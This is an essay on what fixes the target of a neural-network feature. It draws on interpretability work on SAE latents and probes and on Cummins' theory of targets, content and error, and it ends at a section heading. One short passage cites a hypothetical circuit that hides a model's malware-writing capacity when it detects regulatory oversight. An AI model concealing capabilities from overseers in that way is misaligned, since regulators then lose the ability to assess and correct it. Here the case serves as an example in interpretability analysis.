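# What fixes the target of a neural network feature: architecture, function or value judgement

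## Features, labels and the question of what they are about

Interpretability research studies what happens inside artificial neural networks, such as those behind image classifiers and chatbots. Training, rather than a programmer, sets a network's billions of numbers, so nobody knows in advance what its parts do. Researchers search the trained network for parts that respond to something recognisable and label them, for example "horse" or "deception". Labelling a part "horse" implies that it stands for horses, and therefore that it is wrong to respond to a cow. Philosophers of mind have long asked where such standards of correctness come from. Robert Cummins argued in 1996 that they come from the organisation of the working system. On a rival view, somebody has to choose them by making a value judgement.

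*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of saying what a feature is about. Ronge and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, using a public set of sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many separately measurable elements. Another language model, o4-mini, had labelled element 30028 in layer 29 "references to coffee". In a passage about coffee shops and funerals, the element responded to "coff" in both "coffeeshop" and "Coffins". The researchers then gave the network a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The network continued it with "coffin", but wrote "casket" when they turned the element far down.

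One could say that this feature is there for coffee and that "coffin" activated it by mistake, or that nothing inside the network went wrong because the feature tracks a run of letters and o4-mini described it badly. Ronge and colleagues take the second view. They are probably right, but their evidence is mixed. In one passage they report that the feature responds to "coffee" and related words. In another, using a different text, they find no response to the coffee terms and point out that "coffee" is a single token for this network. When they strongly amplified the feature, the network completed "My favorite drink is" with text about coffee instead of a margarita. This result fits both readings, since few other drinks begin with those letters and a spelling detector might have the same effect. That last point is an inference from their printed outputs, not one they draw.

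With more measurements of this kind, we would learn more about when the element responds and what follows, but we would not learn whether a response to a coffin is a mistake. To decide that, we need to know what the element is supposed to represent, which Cummins called its target.

### Activations, units and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector and usually written h. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has about four thousand entries. Each position in the list is a unit, or neuron, and the number there is that unit's activation.

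Early researchers hoped to interpret units one at a time, but they found polysemantic units, which respond strongly to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how this led researchers to move from single units to directions. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each unit, and the activation along it is the weighted sum of the units' activations. If a layer had only two units, with activations 3 and 1, the activation along the direction (0.6, 0.8) would be 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

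In some parts of a network, individual units are special because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. In the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, no operation treats units separately, and a meaningful direction may lie at any angle to them. The coffee element belongs to the residual stream. There is also room for many more directions than units if the directions can overlap a little. The superposition hypothesis, the usual explanation of polysemantic units, is that networks use this room.

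### One word for two things

Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts, and helps cause, a concept's presence or expression. This definition places features inside the network, but many other authors place them outside it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) treats a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, and calls the direction that encodes it the feature vector. Neuroscientists often use the word in a similar way. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) call the ripeness of an apple a feature and what happens in the brain a neural response. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that in machine learning "features" traditionally meant attributes of the input data, whereas interpretability researchers now apply the word to properties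 of the model.

Some papers use "feature" both for something in the network and for something in the world. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post by a philosopher, collects examples from two founding texts of the field. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that weights connect features, which can only be true of something in the network. In the same article, they described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", and these features belong to dogs. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for things like the colour red or a dog's snout, but occasionally for the detectors and directions that respond to them.

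Even when "feature" refers to something inside the network, it can mean a neuron, a direction or a node in a circuit (a connected part of the network that produces some behaviour). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats this variety as a sign of real disagreement about the right level of analysis, and so about which internal items to study. Using "feature" for both an internal item and what it represents is a different problem, because it confuses the two.

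Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend these terms to interpretability researchers. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, such as a unit, a direction or a pattern of activity. The content is what the vehicle represents. On a map, the blue line is a vehicle and the river's course is its content. A vehicle need not have the properties of what it represents, so the line can represent a river without containing water.

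From here on, "feature" means a vehicle inside a network, not a property in the world, and "content" means what a representation is in fact true of. In the coffee case, anyone can download the feature and find it by its layer and number, so there is no doubt about which vehicle is at issue. People can still dispute its content, and whether anything sets a standard that the content could fail to meet.

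### Where a label gets attached

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes research that starts from the parts of a network and looks for their roles from research that starts with a role and looks for a part to fill it. The two most common tools for producing labelled features differ in the same way. With one, researchers label a feature after finding it, while with the other they choose the label before they search.

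A probe starts with the label. A researcher picks a property, for instance whether a sentence is about coffee, and collects sentences marked yes or no. The network reads each sentence, the researcher records the activation vector h at some layer, and a small classifier learns to predict the mark from h:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function converts any number to one between 0 and 1, so that p can serve as a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the predictions fit the marks as closely as possible. This produces a direction, w, for which the researcher already has a name. Errors are easy to count because the researcher has stipulated that any prediction that disagrees with the mark is an error. The probe's errors are distinct from errors by the network it reads, because the network had no part in choosing the marks.

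With a sparse autoencoder (SAE) the label comes last. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activation vectors of the first one. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = ReLU(W·h + b), ĥ = D·z

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of D are directions in the original activation space, and each entry of z, which interpreters call a latent, states how much of one direction to put into the mixture. Training minimises

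‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction, and the other penalises activity in z so that only a few latents are active at a time. λ sets the balance between them. Some versions drop the activity penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z. Ronge and colleagues used dictionaries with about 32,000 latents per layer, eight times the number of units in the layer.

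That formula contains no reference to coffee or any other subject. An automated procedure adds the description afterwards. It gathers passages on which a latent is highly active and asks a language model what they have in common. It may then ask a model to predict, from the description alone, how active the latent will be on new text, and score the description by how well the predictions correlate with its actual activity. Ronge and colleagues stress that such a description rests entirely on what activates the latent, and not on what the latent does to the network's output. The phrase "references to coffee" therefore began as a summary of some passages, and readers only later took it for a statement of what the latent is for.

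### If a feature means whatever makes it fire

One could reply to the coffee case that a feature means whatever makes it fire, that is, whatever pushes its activation well above zero. This definition requires only a list of inputs, not an account of purposes, but it implies that the feature can never fire wrongly. Coffee shops and coffins are both on the list, so the content is "coffee shop or coffin", and the feature was right both times. Any new input that makes it fire would also join the list and become part of the content.

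Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or", and associate it mainly with Jerry Fodor. If a feature cannot be wrong, then it cannot be right in any interesting sense. Error requires a second list, T, of the inputs the feature is supposed to fire on, and something other than the firing has to determine what is on T. A false alarm is then an input on F but not on T, and a miss is an input on T but not on F. If T is just F under another name, neither can occur.

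Interpreters meet this problem whenever they reword a label so that a misfire counts as correct. In the dictionaries that Ronge and colleagues used, a latent in layer 1 is labelled "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins". Responding to a coffin is correct under that label but an error under the label in layer 29. Another latent, labelled for Morocco, also responds to "morsel" and "morals". Amplifying it made the network name Morocco instead of Algeria on one prompt and write about mornings on another. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the latent refers to the letters "mor" and not to the country.

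That correction is sensible. "Begins with mor" is a single property and a better hypothesis than "Morocco or morsels or mornings", so rewording a label need not mean adding alternatives. But rewording still doesn't make error possible. If the rule is always to revise the label until it fits the firing, no firing can count as an error under either label.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make the same point in terms of information in *Use and usability*. On the most permissive notion of representation, which they find fairly common in machine learning, an internal state represents anything it carries information about. They give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image. At first this person reaches left for things on the right, and we want to say that the visual system misrepresents where those things are. But the flipped signal carries exactly as much information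 about location as the normal one, so on the permissive notion there is no misrepresentation.

The permissive notion of representation also leaves open what a feature represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that textbooks call edge detectors. Such a cell's activity correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects, and with a patch of visual texture. If representation is just correlation, the cell represents all three. They do not reject the notion for that reason, since it suits some projects well, such as comparing how different layers encode an input, but it is unsuitable for saying that a network got something wrong.

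Better experiments can narrow the candidates. Pohl and colleagues imagine a search for the brain's response to ripeness that uses apples which are red when ripe and green when not. A response to colour would then look like a response to ripeness. Adding a variety that can be green when ripe would expose the confusion. The coffin example tests the coffee label in the same way, by separating the spelling from the drink. However, such experiments only make F more accurate. They can show that a response follows colour and not ripeness, but not that the response was supposed to follow ripeness and failed.

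Perhaps a feature's content is whatever *usually* activates it, or activates it most strongly, and its other activations are errors. Automated labelling comes close to this when it starts from the passages that activate the feature most. This proposal allows for mistakes, but what counts as a mistake depends on the choice of text. If the collection contained many undertakers' catalogues, the same feature in the same network could count as a coffin feature that activates on espresso bars by mistake. A detector can also be meant for rare events. A kitchen smoke alarm is there to detect fires, even though most of the smoke that sets it off comes from toast.

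### Two words that mislead

In machine learning, "architecture" refers to the layers of a network, the connections between them and the operations they perform, all of which engineers specify before training begins. Sharkey and colleagues count neurons, attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) and layers as architectural components, and argue that networks do not divide naturally into them.

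Cummins meant functional architecture, which is the organisation of a working system into parts with jobs, including the assumptions about other parts that are built into each one. A model can have a network architecture, the engineers' blueprint, without having a functional one. Llama 3.1 8B had its full network architecture just before training, when its weights were random and no part of it had a job that concerned coffee. Two copies of the same design, one trained on English novels and one on protein sequences, share a network architecture but presumably very little functional architecture. So the claim that architecture fixes what a feature is supposed to represent is hopeless if it refers to network architecture, but it is a serious thesis if it refers to functional architecture. It then raises the question of how to find out which jobs the parts of a trained network have.

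"Normative" is more confusing, because people use it in at least three senses. In one sense, something is normative if it has a standard of correctness. For example, a map that shows a bridge upstream of a church when it is actually downstream is wrong even if nobody cares, and the error doesn't by itself oblige anyone to do anything.

The language of value can also mean that a description depends on an interpreter's interests. Williams and colleagues use it this way when they deny that dividing a network into parts is value-neutral. They argue that the best division depends on whether the researcher wants to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. Pohl and colleagues likewise call ripeness the "target feature" of their experiment because the investigator has picked it out, whereas a target in Cummins' sense belongs to the system under study.

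The word's most demanding use involves ethical or political values. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that an interpreter might flag as deceptive because each withholds information the model contains. One hides a capacity to write malware when it detects regulatory oversight. Another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis for chest pain and sends the user to emergency care. Williams and colleagues would remove the first circuit and keep the other two. That decision depends on a view about what people are entitled to know and what protects them, which measuring activations can't provide.

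Much of the dispute over what fixes a feature's target depends on which of these meanings a speaker has in mind. Someone who calls representation normative may mean only that a representation can be wrong, a claim on which Cummins builds his account. A listener who takes "normative" to mean ethical will think this concedes a lot. To get from correctness to ethics, one has to show that only an interpreter's interests could supply the standard of correctness, and that those interests involve a judgement about what is good or worthwhile. Either step can fail without the other. The second may fail, for example, because an interpreter may only want to predict which word the network will produce next.

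## Target, content and error in Cummins' account

In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins (1996) starts by asking what is required for a representation to be wrong, and uses the answer to constrain his theory of what a representation is. Philosophers working on the disjunction problem had usually started with a theory of what representations mean and then tried to make it allow for error.

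Cummins builds on a remark Jerry Fodor made to him in conversation, that error occurs when someone applies a representation to a thing it is not true of. A person who mistakes a cow in fog for a horse applies a representation of a horse to a cow. The content is a horse, and the target is the cow. Cummins thinks earlier theories struggled with misrepresentation because they did not allow for both content and target.

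### The chess machine

The book's main example is an imaginary chess program in an endgame. It plays White, and has a king, a bishop and a knight against Black's lone king. The program stores a position as a matrix, POS(row, column), in which each entry gives the piece on one square. In the starting position, P1,

POS(1,7) = k, POS(2,6) = B, POS(3,5) = KN, POS(3,7) = K,

and every other entry is 0. The small k is Black's king, and KN is White's knight.

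A subroutine called LOOK-AHEAD predicts that Black's king will step into the corner. If White then leaves that king no legal move, without giving check, the game is a draw by stalemate. To prevent this, LOOK-AHEAD tests moving White's king one square diagonally away, which gives Black's king a square to go to, and predicts that Black will go there. Cummins calls this series of three moves M and the resulting position P2. On the matrix, M puts Black's king at (2,8) and White's king at (4,6), and leaves the other two pieces where they were.

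LOOK-AHEAD needs a matrix for P2 to judge the king move, M. Because of some fault, it builds one for P3 instead, which is a stalemate. It concludes that M leads to a draw and rejects it, although M would have let the game continue.

The program made no mistake before it built that matrix. When it recorded the board, the target and the content were both P1, and when it recorded the moves under consideration, both were M. For the matrix, its third representation, the target was P2, the position after M, but the content was P3, the position that satisfies the matrix. This mismatch is an error because Cummins defines error as producing a representation whose target on that occasion does not satisfy its content.

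The program's conclusion about M is false, but its reasoning is sound, because P3 really is a stalemate. Cummins thinks a theory of representation should let us separate bad information from bad reasoning in this way. In the book's fourth chapter, he points out that if we misrepresent the facts to Sherlock Holmes, Holmes will name the wrong culprit even though he reasons flawlessly.

The program builds a matrix at this point because it has to represent the position after M before it can choose a move. The target explains this, but not why the matrix came out as P3. Explaining that would require tracing the program's steps to find the fault.

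### Intenders and applications

The matrix depicts P3, so it cannot be what makes P2 the target. According to Cummins, P2 is the target because the function of building a matrix at that point in the computation is to represent the position after M. He calls a mechanism with this kind of function an intender. The human visual system might be an intender whose function is to represent the sizes, shapes and distances of nearby objects, and it might contain simpler intenders for edges and corners. "Intend" is a technical term here, and an intender need not have conscious intentions.

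Programming variables show most clearly how an intender works. A variable is a named place where a program stores a value. Suppose the chess program has a variable called CURRENT_POSITION. Any routine that needs the current position looks up this variable and treats whatever matrix it finds there as that position. If a fault has put the wrong matrix there, the routine will still use it and choose a move for the wrong board. The assumption that the variable holds the current position is built into the program's logical design. Cummins remarks that "we name variables after targets", but the name does not determine the target. If a programmer renamed the variable X17 throughout, the routines would still use it in the same way, and it would have the same target.

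The target depends on both the intender and the game. The intender's function is to represent the current position, and the game determines which position that is, so the same intender has a new target after every move.

For this reason Cummins distinguishes a type of representation, such as the matrix for P3, from the occasions on which a system produces it. Content belongs to the type and the target to the occasion, so the same representation can be right on one occasion and wrong on another. In his example, Pavlov's dog has learned to expect food when a bell rings. The bell causes a representation of food in an intender whose function is to represent the expected stimulus, which is correct. If the bell caused the same representation in an intender for current sounds, the representation would be an error.

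When an intender produces a representation, Cummins calls the result an application of the representation to the target. An application has a content of its own, which depends on both ingredients:

application content = f(content of the representation, target)

The matrix for P3 represents an arrangement of pieces but not when it occurs. When the intender for the position after M produces this matrix, the resulting application has the content that *the position after M is P3*. If the same matrix were stored under CURRENT_POSITION, the content would be that *the current position is P3*. An application is correct if its content is true and an error if its content is false.

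The matrix supplies part of the content "the position after M is P3", and the place where it is stored supplies the rest, so no data structure in the program has to spell out the whole sentence. Listing a system's representations is therefore not enough to find out what it believes. On Cummins' account, beliefs and desires are applications that play different roles in the system's thinking.

Two beliefs can have the same content but different targets. Suppose one intender has the function of representing what is in the basket, and another has the function of representing where the cat is. If the first produces a representation of the cat, or the second produces a representation of the basket, the result is a belief that the cat is in the basket. But even a good representation of the cat would be an error in the second intender, because its function is to represent a location.

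Intenders can also contain other intenders. The program cannot work out the position after M until it has a value for M, so the intender for the position after M contains the intender for M. Storing a different series of moves in M gives the outer intender a different target. A system with a limited number of intenders can therefore have an unlimited number of targets, most of them temporary.

### Why error is not falsehood

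A representation can be true and still be in error, as Cummins shows with an example about an exam. A student learns that letters are easier to recognise inside words than alone, and that the same is true of pronounceable non-words, but remembers only the first fact. A multiple-choice question then asks for the best description of this effect, and the student picks the statement about words. The answer is wrong even though the statement is true, because the student had to represent the better of the two descriptions on offer and the other one was better.

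A falsehood can also be correct. In a proof by contradiction, a mathematician supposes something false, such as that the square root of two is a fraction, to show that it leads to absurdity. If that supposition is the target, representing the false proposition is correct, and representing its true negation is an error. Goals are similar, because they mostly describe what is not yet the case. Many representations, including the chess matrix, cannot be true or false. Cummins therefore uses "correctness" rather than "truth" as the opposite of error.

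Cummins also distinguishes targets from referents. A representation's referent is the thing it picks out, which is part of its content. Suppose someone looks in a mirror, and an intender whose function is to represent the left hand produces a representation that refers to the right hand. This is an error because the referent is not the target. If the two were always the same, a representation could never refer to the wrong thing.

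The distinction between target and content is easy to miss with a word like "I". In the sentence "I am rich", the word refers to the speaker, but the speaker need not be its target. If the speaker has to represent that Scrooge is rich, then "I am rich" is an error, even if the speaker is also rich.

### The case for independence

Cummins says that a representation cannot specify its own target. It could include the words "my target is the Eiffel Tower", but they would have no effect on what its target was. Anyone who reads those words produces a representation of what they mean. The target of that representation is the meaning of the sentence, not the Eiffel Tower, because the mechanism for understanding language produces it.

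His full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A representation is in error when the thing to which the system applies it does not satisfy its content.
2. Systems make such errors, and the errors help to explain what they do.
3. If the content determined the target, or the target the content, there could be no mismatch.
4. So something other than the content must determine the target.
5. On any given occasion, the target depends on the function of the intender that produces the representation.
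6. To specify a system's functional architecture is, among other things, to specify which intenders it can have.
7. So the functional architecture fixes which targets are possible, and the state of the world settles which of them is the actual target.

The third premise is slightly too strong. A system could follow a rule that links contents to targets so that they never match, and then it would always be wrong. This only slightly weakens the argument, which requires just that content and target must be able to vary separately for a system to be capable of both error and correctness.

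Some of the best support for treating target and content separately comes from cases in which a system cannot represent its target. *More about Error*, the book's third chapter, calls these forced errors. On the Fahrenheit scale, one temperature can have twice the number of another without being twice as hot, so the scale misrepresents ratios of temperature however carefully people use it. The chess matrix has a similar limitation, though Cummins does not use it as an example. It records where the pieces stand but not whose turn it is, and whether a position is a stalemate depends on both. If an intender's function were to represent the board together with the player to move, no such matrix could be fully correct. In an unforced error, the system has the means to represent the target but produces something else, as the chess program does with P2.

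The second premise is more controversial. *More about Error* leads into a long attack on what Cummins calls use theories, according to which a representation's content is whatever the system applies it to when the use is correct. A use theorist has to say which uses are correct without relying on the content, and Cummins thinks that nothing in nature guarantees correct use. *The scientific use of 'representation' and 'function'*, a 2008 paper on this part of the book, describes the resulting charge as vacuity, because if a representation's content just summarizes how the system uses it, the content cannot explain that use.

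A use theorist can reply that the program made no mistake, because it may have been playing a slightly different game well. Cummins calls this game "schess", and grants that on a use theory every apparent error would be better evidence that we had misread the program than that it had erred. In an earlier book, *Meaning and Mental Representation*, he had accepted something close to this view: the program was wrong relative to one interpretation and right relative to another, and there was no further fact about which it really was. He says in the fourth chapter of the 1996 book that he blushes to admit this. He now objects that a relative standard of error works only if something other than use has already fixed the contents.

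The same difficulty arises for the target, however. Even if the matrix definitely represents P3, someone could ask why the intender's function is to represent the position after M in chess and not the corresponding position in schess. The argument from error shows that content and target require separate sources, but not that a functional architecture is definite enough to be the source of targets.

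Cummins' example of a faulty calculator strengthens this worry. The calculator adds 19, 18 and 25. The right-hand column comes to 22, so it should write 2 and carry 20. It carries 10 instead and gets 52 rather than 62. One could call it an adder that misrepresented a carry, or a "shmadder" that did what shmadders do. Cummins admits that there seems to be little reason to prefer either description. He thinks the difference matters in richer cases, where we have to distinguish a system that reasons badly from one that reasons well from bad information. That is a good reason to want a notion of error, but it gives us no way to establish that a particular calculator is an adder.

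The sixth premise assumes a clear distinction between how a system is built and what it currently contains. The distinction is easy to draw in an ordinary program, where the variables and routines stay the same while the stored values change. Cummins notes that connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, are not committed to such a distinction, which matters when applying the argument to a trained network.

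### What a system needs and what its design assumes

Cummins introduces the chess example by describing the target as what the system needs to represent. Later in the chapter he distinguishes two things this could mean. He rejects the first conception, which he calls epistemic, on which the target is whatever the system would have to represent in order to succeed. He accepts the second, on which the target is what the system "expects" to find when it looks up the representation. By "expects" he means only that the system's design incorporates an assumption about what a particular intender's representations will be representations of. This makes the target a matter of architecture or design.

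One of his reasons is that a system may fail no matter what it represents, because success usually depends on much besides a single representation. If the chess program evaluates positions badly, it may lose the game whichever matrix it builds for the position after M. On the need conception, that matrix would then have no target, so it could be neither right nor wrong.

Another reason is that a system can succeed by luck. Cummins mentions a system that does well because it wrongly rejects a move whose consequences it has misrepresented. Suppose that White's king move would have let Black capture the knight a few moves later, beyond the point where LOOK-AHEAD stops. The program builds the matrix for P3, so it avoids the move and goes on to win. If the target were whatever the program had to represent in order to win, P3 would plausibly be the target, and there would have been no error. But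 the program did get the position wrong and won in spite of that, which we can say only if the target does not depend on the result.

*More about Error* makes a related distinction between accuracy and effectiveness. A field mouse may be better off with a fast visual system that often mistakes crows for hawks than with a slow one that seldom does. Each mistake is still an error and wastes some of the mouse's time and energy. Similarly, an atlas map that leaves out most of the streets may be more useful than a complete map too crowded to read, but it is less accurate. Accuracy and the seriousness of an error both come in degrees, but neither is a measure of the other.

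In the next chapter Cummins describes a trout for which a correct representation would be a handicap. Light bends at the surface of the water, so an insect above it appears displaced. If the trout's jumping routine already compensates for this, a trout that correctly represented the insect's position would compensate for a displacement that wasn't there, and miss. Cummins uses the example to argue against theories that define correct use as adaptive use, but it counts equally against the idea that a target is whatever the system must represent to succeed.

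The design conception has another advantage, relevant to the dispute over value judgements. Saying what a system needs requires saying what it needs it for. For the chess program, somebody would have to decide whether success means winning, drawing against stronger players or giving a beginner an enjoyable game. The design conception only requires finding out which routines look up the variable and what they assume about it.

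This is straightforward when a programmer has written the routines. It is harder when no one has, because it is less clear what it means for a design to contain an assumption. Cummins' account of targets rests on chapter 2 of the book, where he offers only "rough indications and a few examples" and leaves a longer treatment for later. Chapter 8 is titled "Target Fixation". Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, reports that Cummins proposes to explain the metaphor of intending through a naturalistic theory of purposes. Her own theory, which appeals to what evolution selected a mechanism to do, would be one candidate.

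### Content as isomorphism

Cummins also has to explain why the matrix for P3 has P3 as its content. He has rejected use theories, so he cannot appeal to how the program uses the matrix. According to Millikan, his answer is that a representation represents whatever it is isomorphic to, which roughly means whatever has the same structure.

Two structures are isomorphic if there is a way to pair off their elements one to one that preserves the relations between them. Suppose that the elements of the first structure stand in a relation R and those of the second in a relation S. The pairing f then has to satisfy

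R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b))

for any elements a and b of the first structure. In the chess example, f pairs each entry of the matrix with a square on the board. Let R hold between two different entries whose row numbers differ by at most one and whose column numbers differ by at most one, and let S hold between two squares that touch at a side or a corner. R then holds between two entries exactly when S holds between the corresponding squares. The program can therefore find out which squares a king could step to by doing arithmetic on row and column numbers.

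Millikan describes representations, on Cummins' view, as standing proxy for what they represent, because a system that works with an isomorphic structure can adjust its behaviour to the thing represented. Cummins makes the same point about the cognitive maps animals use to find their way around. Their isomorphism to the animal's surroundings explains their usefulness, and not the other way round. So on this theory content depends only on structure, whereas a target depends on a function.

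A structure is usually isomorphic to many things, and Millikan reports that Cummins takes it to represent all of them equally. On this view, a chess matrix represents both the pieces on a wooden board and pieces in the same arrangement on a screen. Cummins regards this as harmless so long as content does not become indiscriminate. The intender singles out one of the boards, so the matrix does not have to.

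The pairing raises a more serious problem. The matrix for P1 has Black's king in row 1. If row 1 stands for Black's end of the board, the king is on its own back row. If row 1 stands for White's end, the king has crossed the whole board. Both pairings preserve the relation of touching, and stranger pairings would preserve other relations. Millikan objects that without a definite rule for mapping the matrix onto the board, there is no fact about whether the matrix is correct. Johnson (2002), whose dissertation *Structural Semantics* builds on Cummins' theory, calls this family of difficulties the uniqueness problem. Johnson replaces isomorphism with homomorphism, a structure-preserving mapping that can send several elements to the same one, but still has to spend much of the dissertation on the problem.

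An error is a mismatch between content and target, so if the content is indeterminate, the error is too. One possible solution is to let the system's representational scheme supply the mapping rule. Cummins counts both the scheme and the intenders as part of the specification of a functional architecture. Content and target would then depend on different parts of the architecture, and they could still vary separately. For example, CURRENT_POSITION and POSITION_AFTER_M could use the same scheme but have different targets. The drawback is that what a matrix represents would depend on the system it belongs to, and not on its structure alone.

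### Detectors that only light up

A representation can get content from its structure only if it has some structure. A chess matrix has sixty-four entries that can vary, and a map has many roads and distances, but a simple detector may have only two states, on and off. Millikan quotes Cummins' remark that detectors for different things might all respond in the same way when their targets are present, because in the simplest case a detector just "lights up". Cummins concludes that the content of such a signal is "disappearingly small".

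A smoke alarm and a burglar alarm can make the same sound, but it means that there is smoke in one case and a burglar in the other because of what each device is there to detect. On Cummins' account, the target determines whether the message is about smoke or a burglar. As Millikan puts it, the signal itself contributes something like a yes or a no.

A detector can still be wrong, because the application can be false. If a smoke alarm sounds in a kitchen without smoke, the application's content, that there is smoke, is false.

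Cummins uses the distinction between target and content to reinterpret Fred Dretske's 1986 theory of error. Dretske proposed that what a state means depends on what it has the function of indicating, and that it misrepresents when it fails to indicate what it should. Cummins agrees that this allows for error, but thinks Dretske has in effect defined the state's target and called it a meaning. He adds that most representations do not have the function of indicating anything, and that such functions belong to particular uses of a representation, not to the representation type.

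If Cummins is right about detectors, calling a cell an edge detector is almost entirely a claim about its target, and so about its function, and hardly at all about the content of its signal. The same would be true of the label on a latent in a sparse autoencoder, if a latent is a detector in his sense, though Cummins does not apply his remark this way himself.

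## Functions: selection, causal role and design

Cummins calls the target "essentially a functional notion", so both his account of error and his view of detectors require facts about what the parts of a system are for. Philosophers, usually taking the heart as their example, disagree about what these facts consist in, and some doubt that any of them hold independently of the person describing the system.

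A heart pumps blood, makes a thumping sound and adds weight to the chest. Most people would say that pumping is its function and the other two are side effects. They would also say that a heart malfunctions if it is too damaged to pump, but not if it pumps silently. A theory of functions should either support these judgements or give a reason to drop them.

### Three accounts of what a heart is for

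Functions are easiest to explain in artefacts. A mechanical heart's function is to pump blood because engineers built it to do that, but nobody engineered natural hearts. According to Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, Cummins concluded in the 1970s that only artefacts have functions in the sense of things they are supposed to do.

The designer's intention also can't explain where representation comes from. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, accepts that design gives artefacts functions, but doesn't use design to explain representation because an intention is itself a mental state about something. It would be circular to explain how mental states come to be about things by citing other mental states.

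Larry Wright instead defined function in terms of history. F is a function of S if F is a consequence of S's being there and S is there because it does F. Pumping blood is a function of hearts because it results from their being there and explains why they are there. Thumping also results from hearts being there, but it doesn't explain why they are there. Christopher Boorse objected that the definition covers too much, and Shea gives two examples. A small rock on a river bed may stay where it is because it holds a larger rock in place above it. A leaking gas hose may go on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it, so Wright's definition would make poisoning repairers a function of the leak.

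Millikan's theory excludes the rock and the hose by requiring a history of copying. Roughly, a thing has what she calls the proper function F if it was copied from earlier things and exists because they did F, thanks to features it inherited from them. A person's heart descends in this way from hearts that kept the person's ancestors alive by pumping, so pumping is its selected function. A heart can have this function without being able to perform it. One that has never pumped still belongs to the same line of descent, so it is failing to perform its function.

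New things can have selected functions too. Ryder and colleagues describe the mechanism that changes a chameleon's colour, whose function is to match the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on. On a tartan rug, the skin might take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever displayed. That pattern would still have the function of hiding the chameleon from predators, which it derives from the mechanism that produced it. Any theory of representation needs something like these derived functions, since many representations are new.

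Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, left history out of his own account. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* quotes his definition, which amounts to the following. Relative to an analysis A of a system S's capacity to ψ, the function of x in S is to φ if and only if

- x can φ in S, and
- A explains, appropriately and adequately, how S is able to ψ, and does so partly by citing x's ability to φ.

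For the heart, S is the circulatory system and ψ is carrying oxygen, waste and hormones around the body. The analysis A divides this capacity into simpler ones, such as pumping and directing the flow. The heart can pump, and its pumping helps explain the transport, so pumping is its function relative to this analysis.

Now let S be the patient's body and ψ its capacity to reveal its condition to a doctor with a stethoscope. The thumping helps explain that capacity, so it is a function of the heart relative to the new analysis. Ryder and colleagues write that, on this account, one capacity is privileged over another "only by our interests as investigators". Functions of this kind are called causal-role functions.

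Cummins ignored history because he thought that what a heart does is causally irrelevant to its presence. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* quotes his argument that a heart has to be there before it can do anything. This is true of any single heart, but earlier hearts helped to cause it by keeping its owner's ancestors alive, which is all that Wright and Millikan need.

Biologists may have a use for both notions, and Millikan treats both as apparently useful. But Cummins's 1975 definition may not be enough even for physiology, where causal-role functions seem to fit best. Neander (2017) argues in *Functional analysis and the species design* that physiologists explaining how bodies and brains work use a notion of normal, proper function that differs from Cummins's.

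### Which functions do targets require?

Cummins's 1975 definition of function fits badly with his 1996 book, in which he wants targets to belong to the system regardless of who is analysing it. If an intender has its function only relative to a capacity that somebody has chosen to analyse, then its target also depends on that choice. The chess program's faulty matrix might then be an error relative to the program's capacity to win, but not relative to its capacity to amuse beginners.

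The definition also requires that x *can* φ. Ryder and colleagues point out that a causal-role function is always something its bearer succeeds in doing. Occasional errors may be compatible with this, because an intender that usually represents its target correctly has the capacity to do so.

Forced errors are harder to accommodate. If an intender can store only Fahrenheit temperatures, it cannot represent temperature ratios correctly, so by the 1975 definition that could not be its function. It would then not have those ratios as a target, and failing to represent them would not be an error. Extending the point to forced errors is an inference from the two works, but it suggests that Cummins needs a kind of function that his earlier definition excludes.

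Millikan and Shea understand the functions in Cummins's 1996 book differently. Millikan takes Cummins to be relying on a theory such as her own, in which selection determines what a mechanism is for, so that targets depend on history. Shea cites the book's theory as one that retains the permissiveness of the 1975 definition, because it has no principled way to say which of a system's capacities matter. On this reading, targets depend at least partly on the analyst.

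Cummins could adopt Millikan's reading without contradicting his attack on use theories. *More about Error* counts adaptation-based theories as use theories only if they explain a representation's *content* by what the system applied it to in the cases that led to the mechanism being copied. Selection could still explain targets, but Cummins would have to abandon his view that nothing in nature is supposed to do anything.

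He could also try to restrict the capacities that count. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Ernest Nagel held that a component's function is always relative to a goal state of the larger system. Shea reports that Neander privileges capacities such as a toad's capacity to catch prey. If a toad has the goal of catching prey, the analyst doesn't have to supply one. But someone still has to explain why the toad's goal is catching prey and not feeding herons, which looks very like the original question about functions.

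### Reading a structure in two ways

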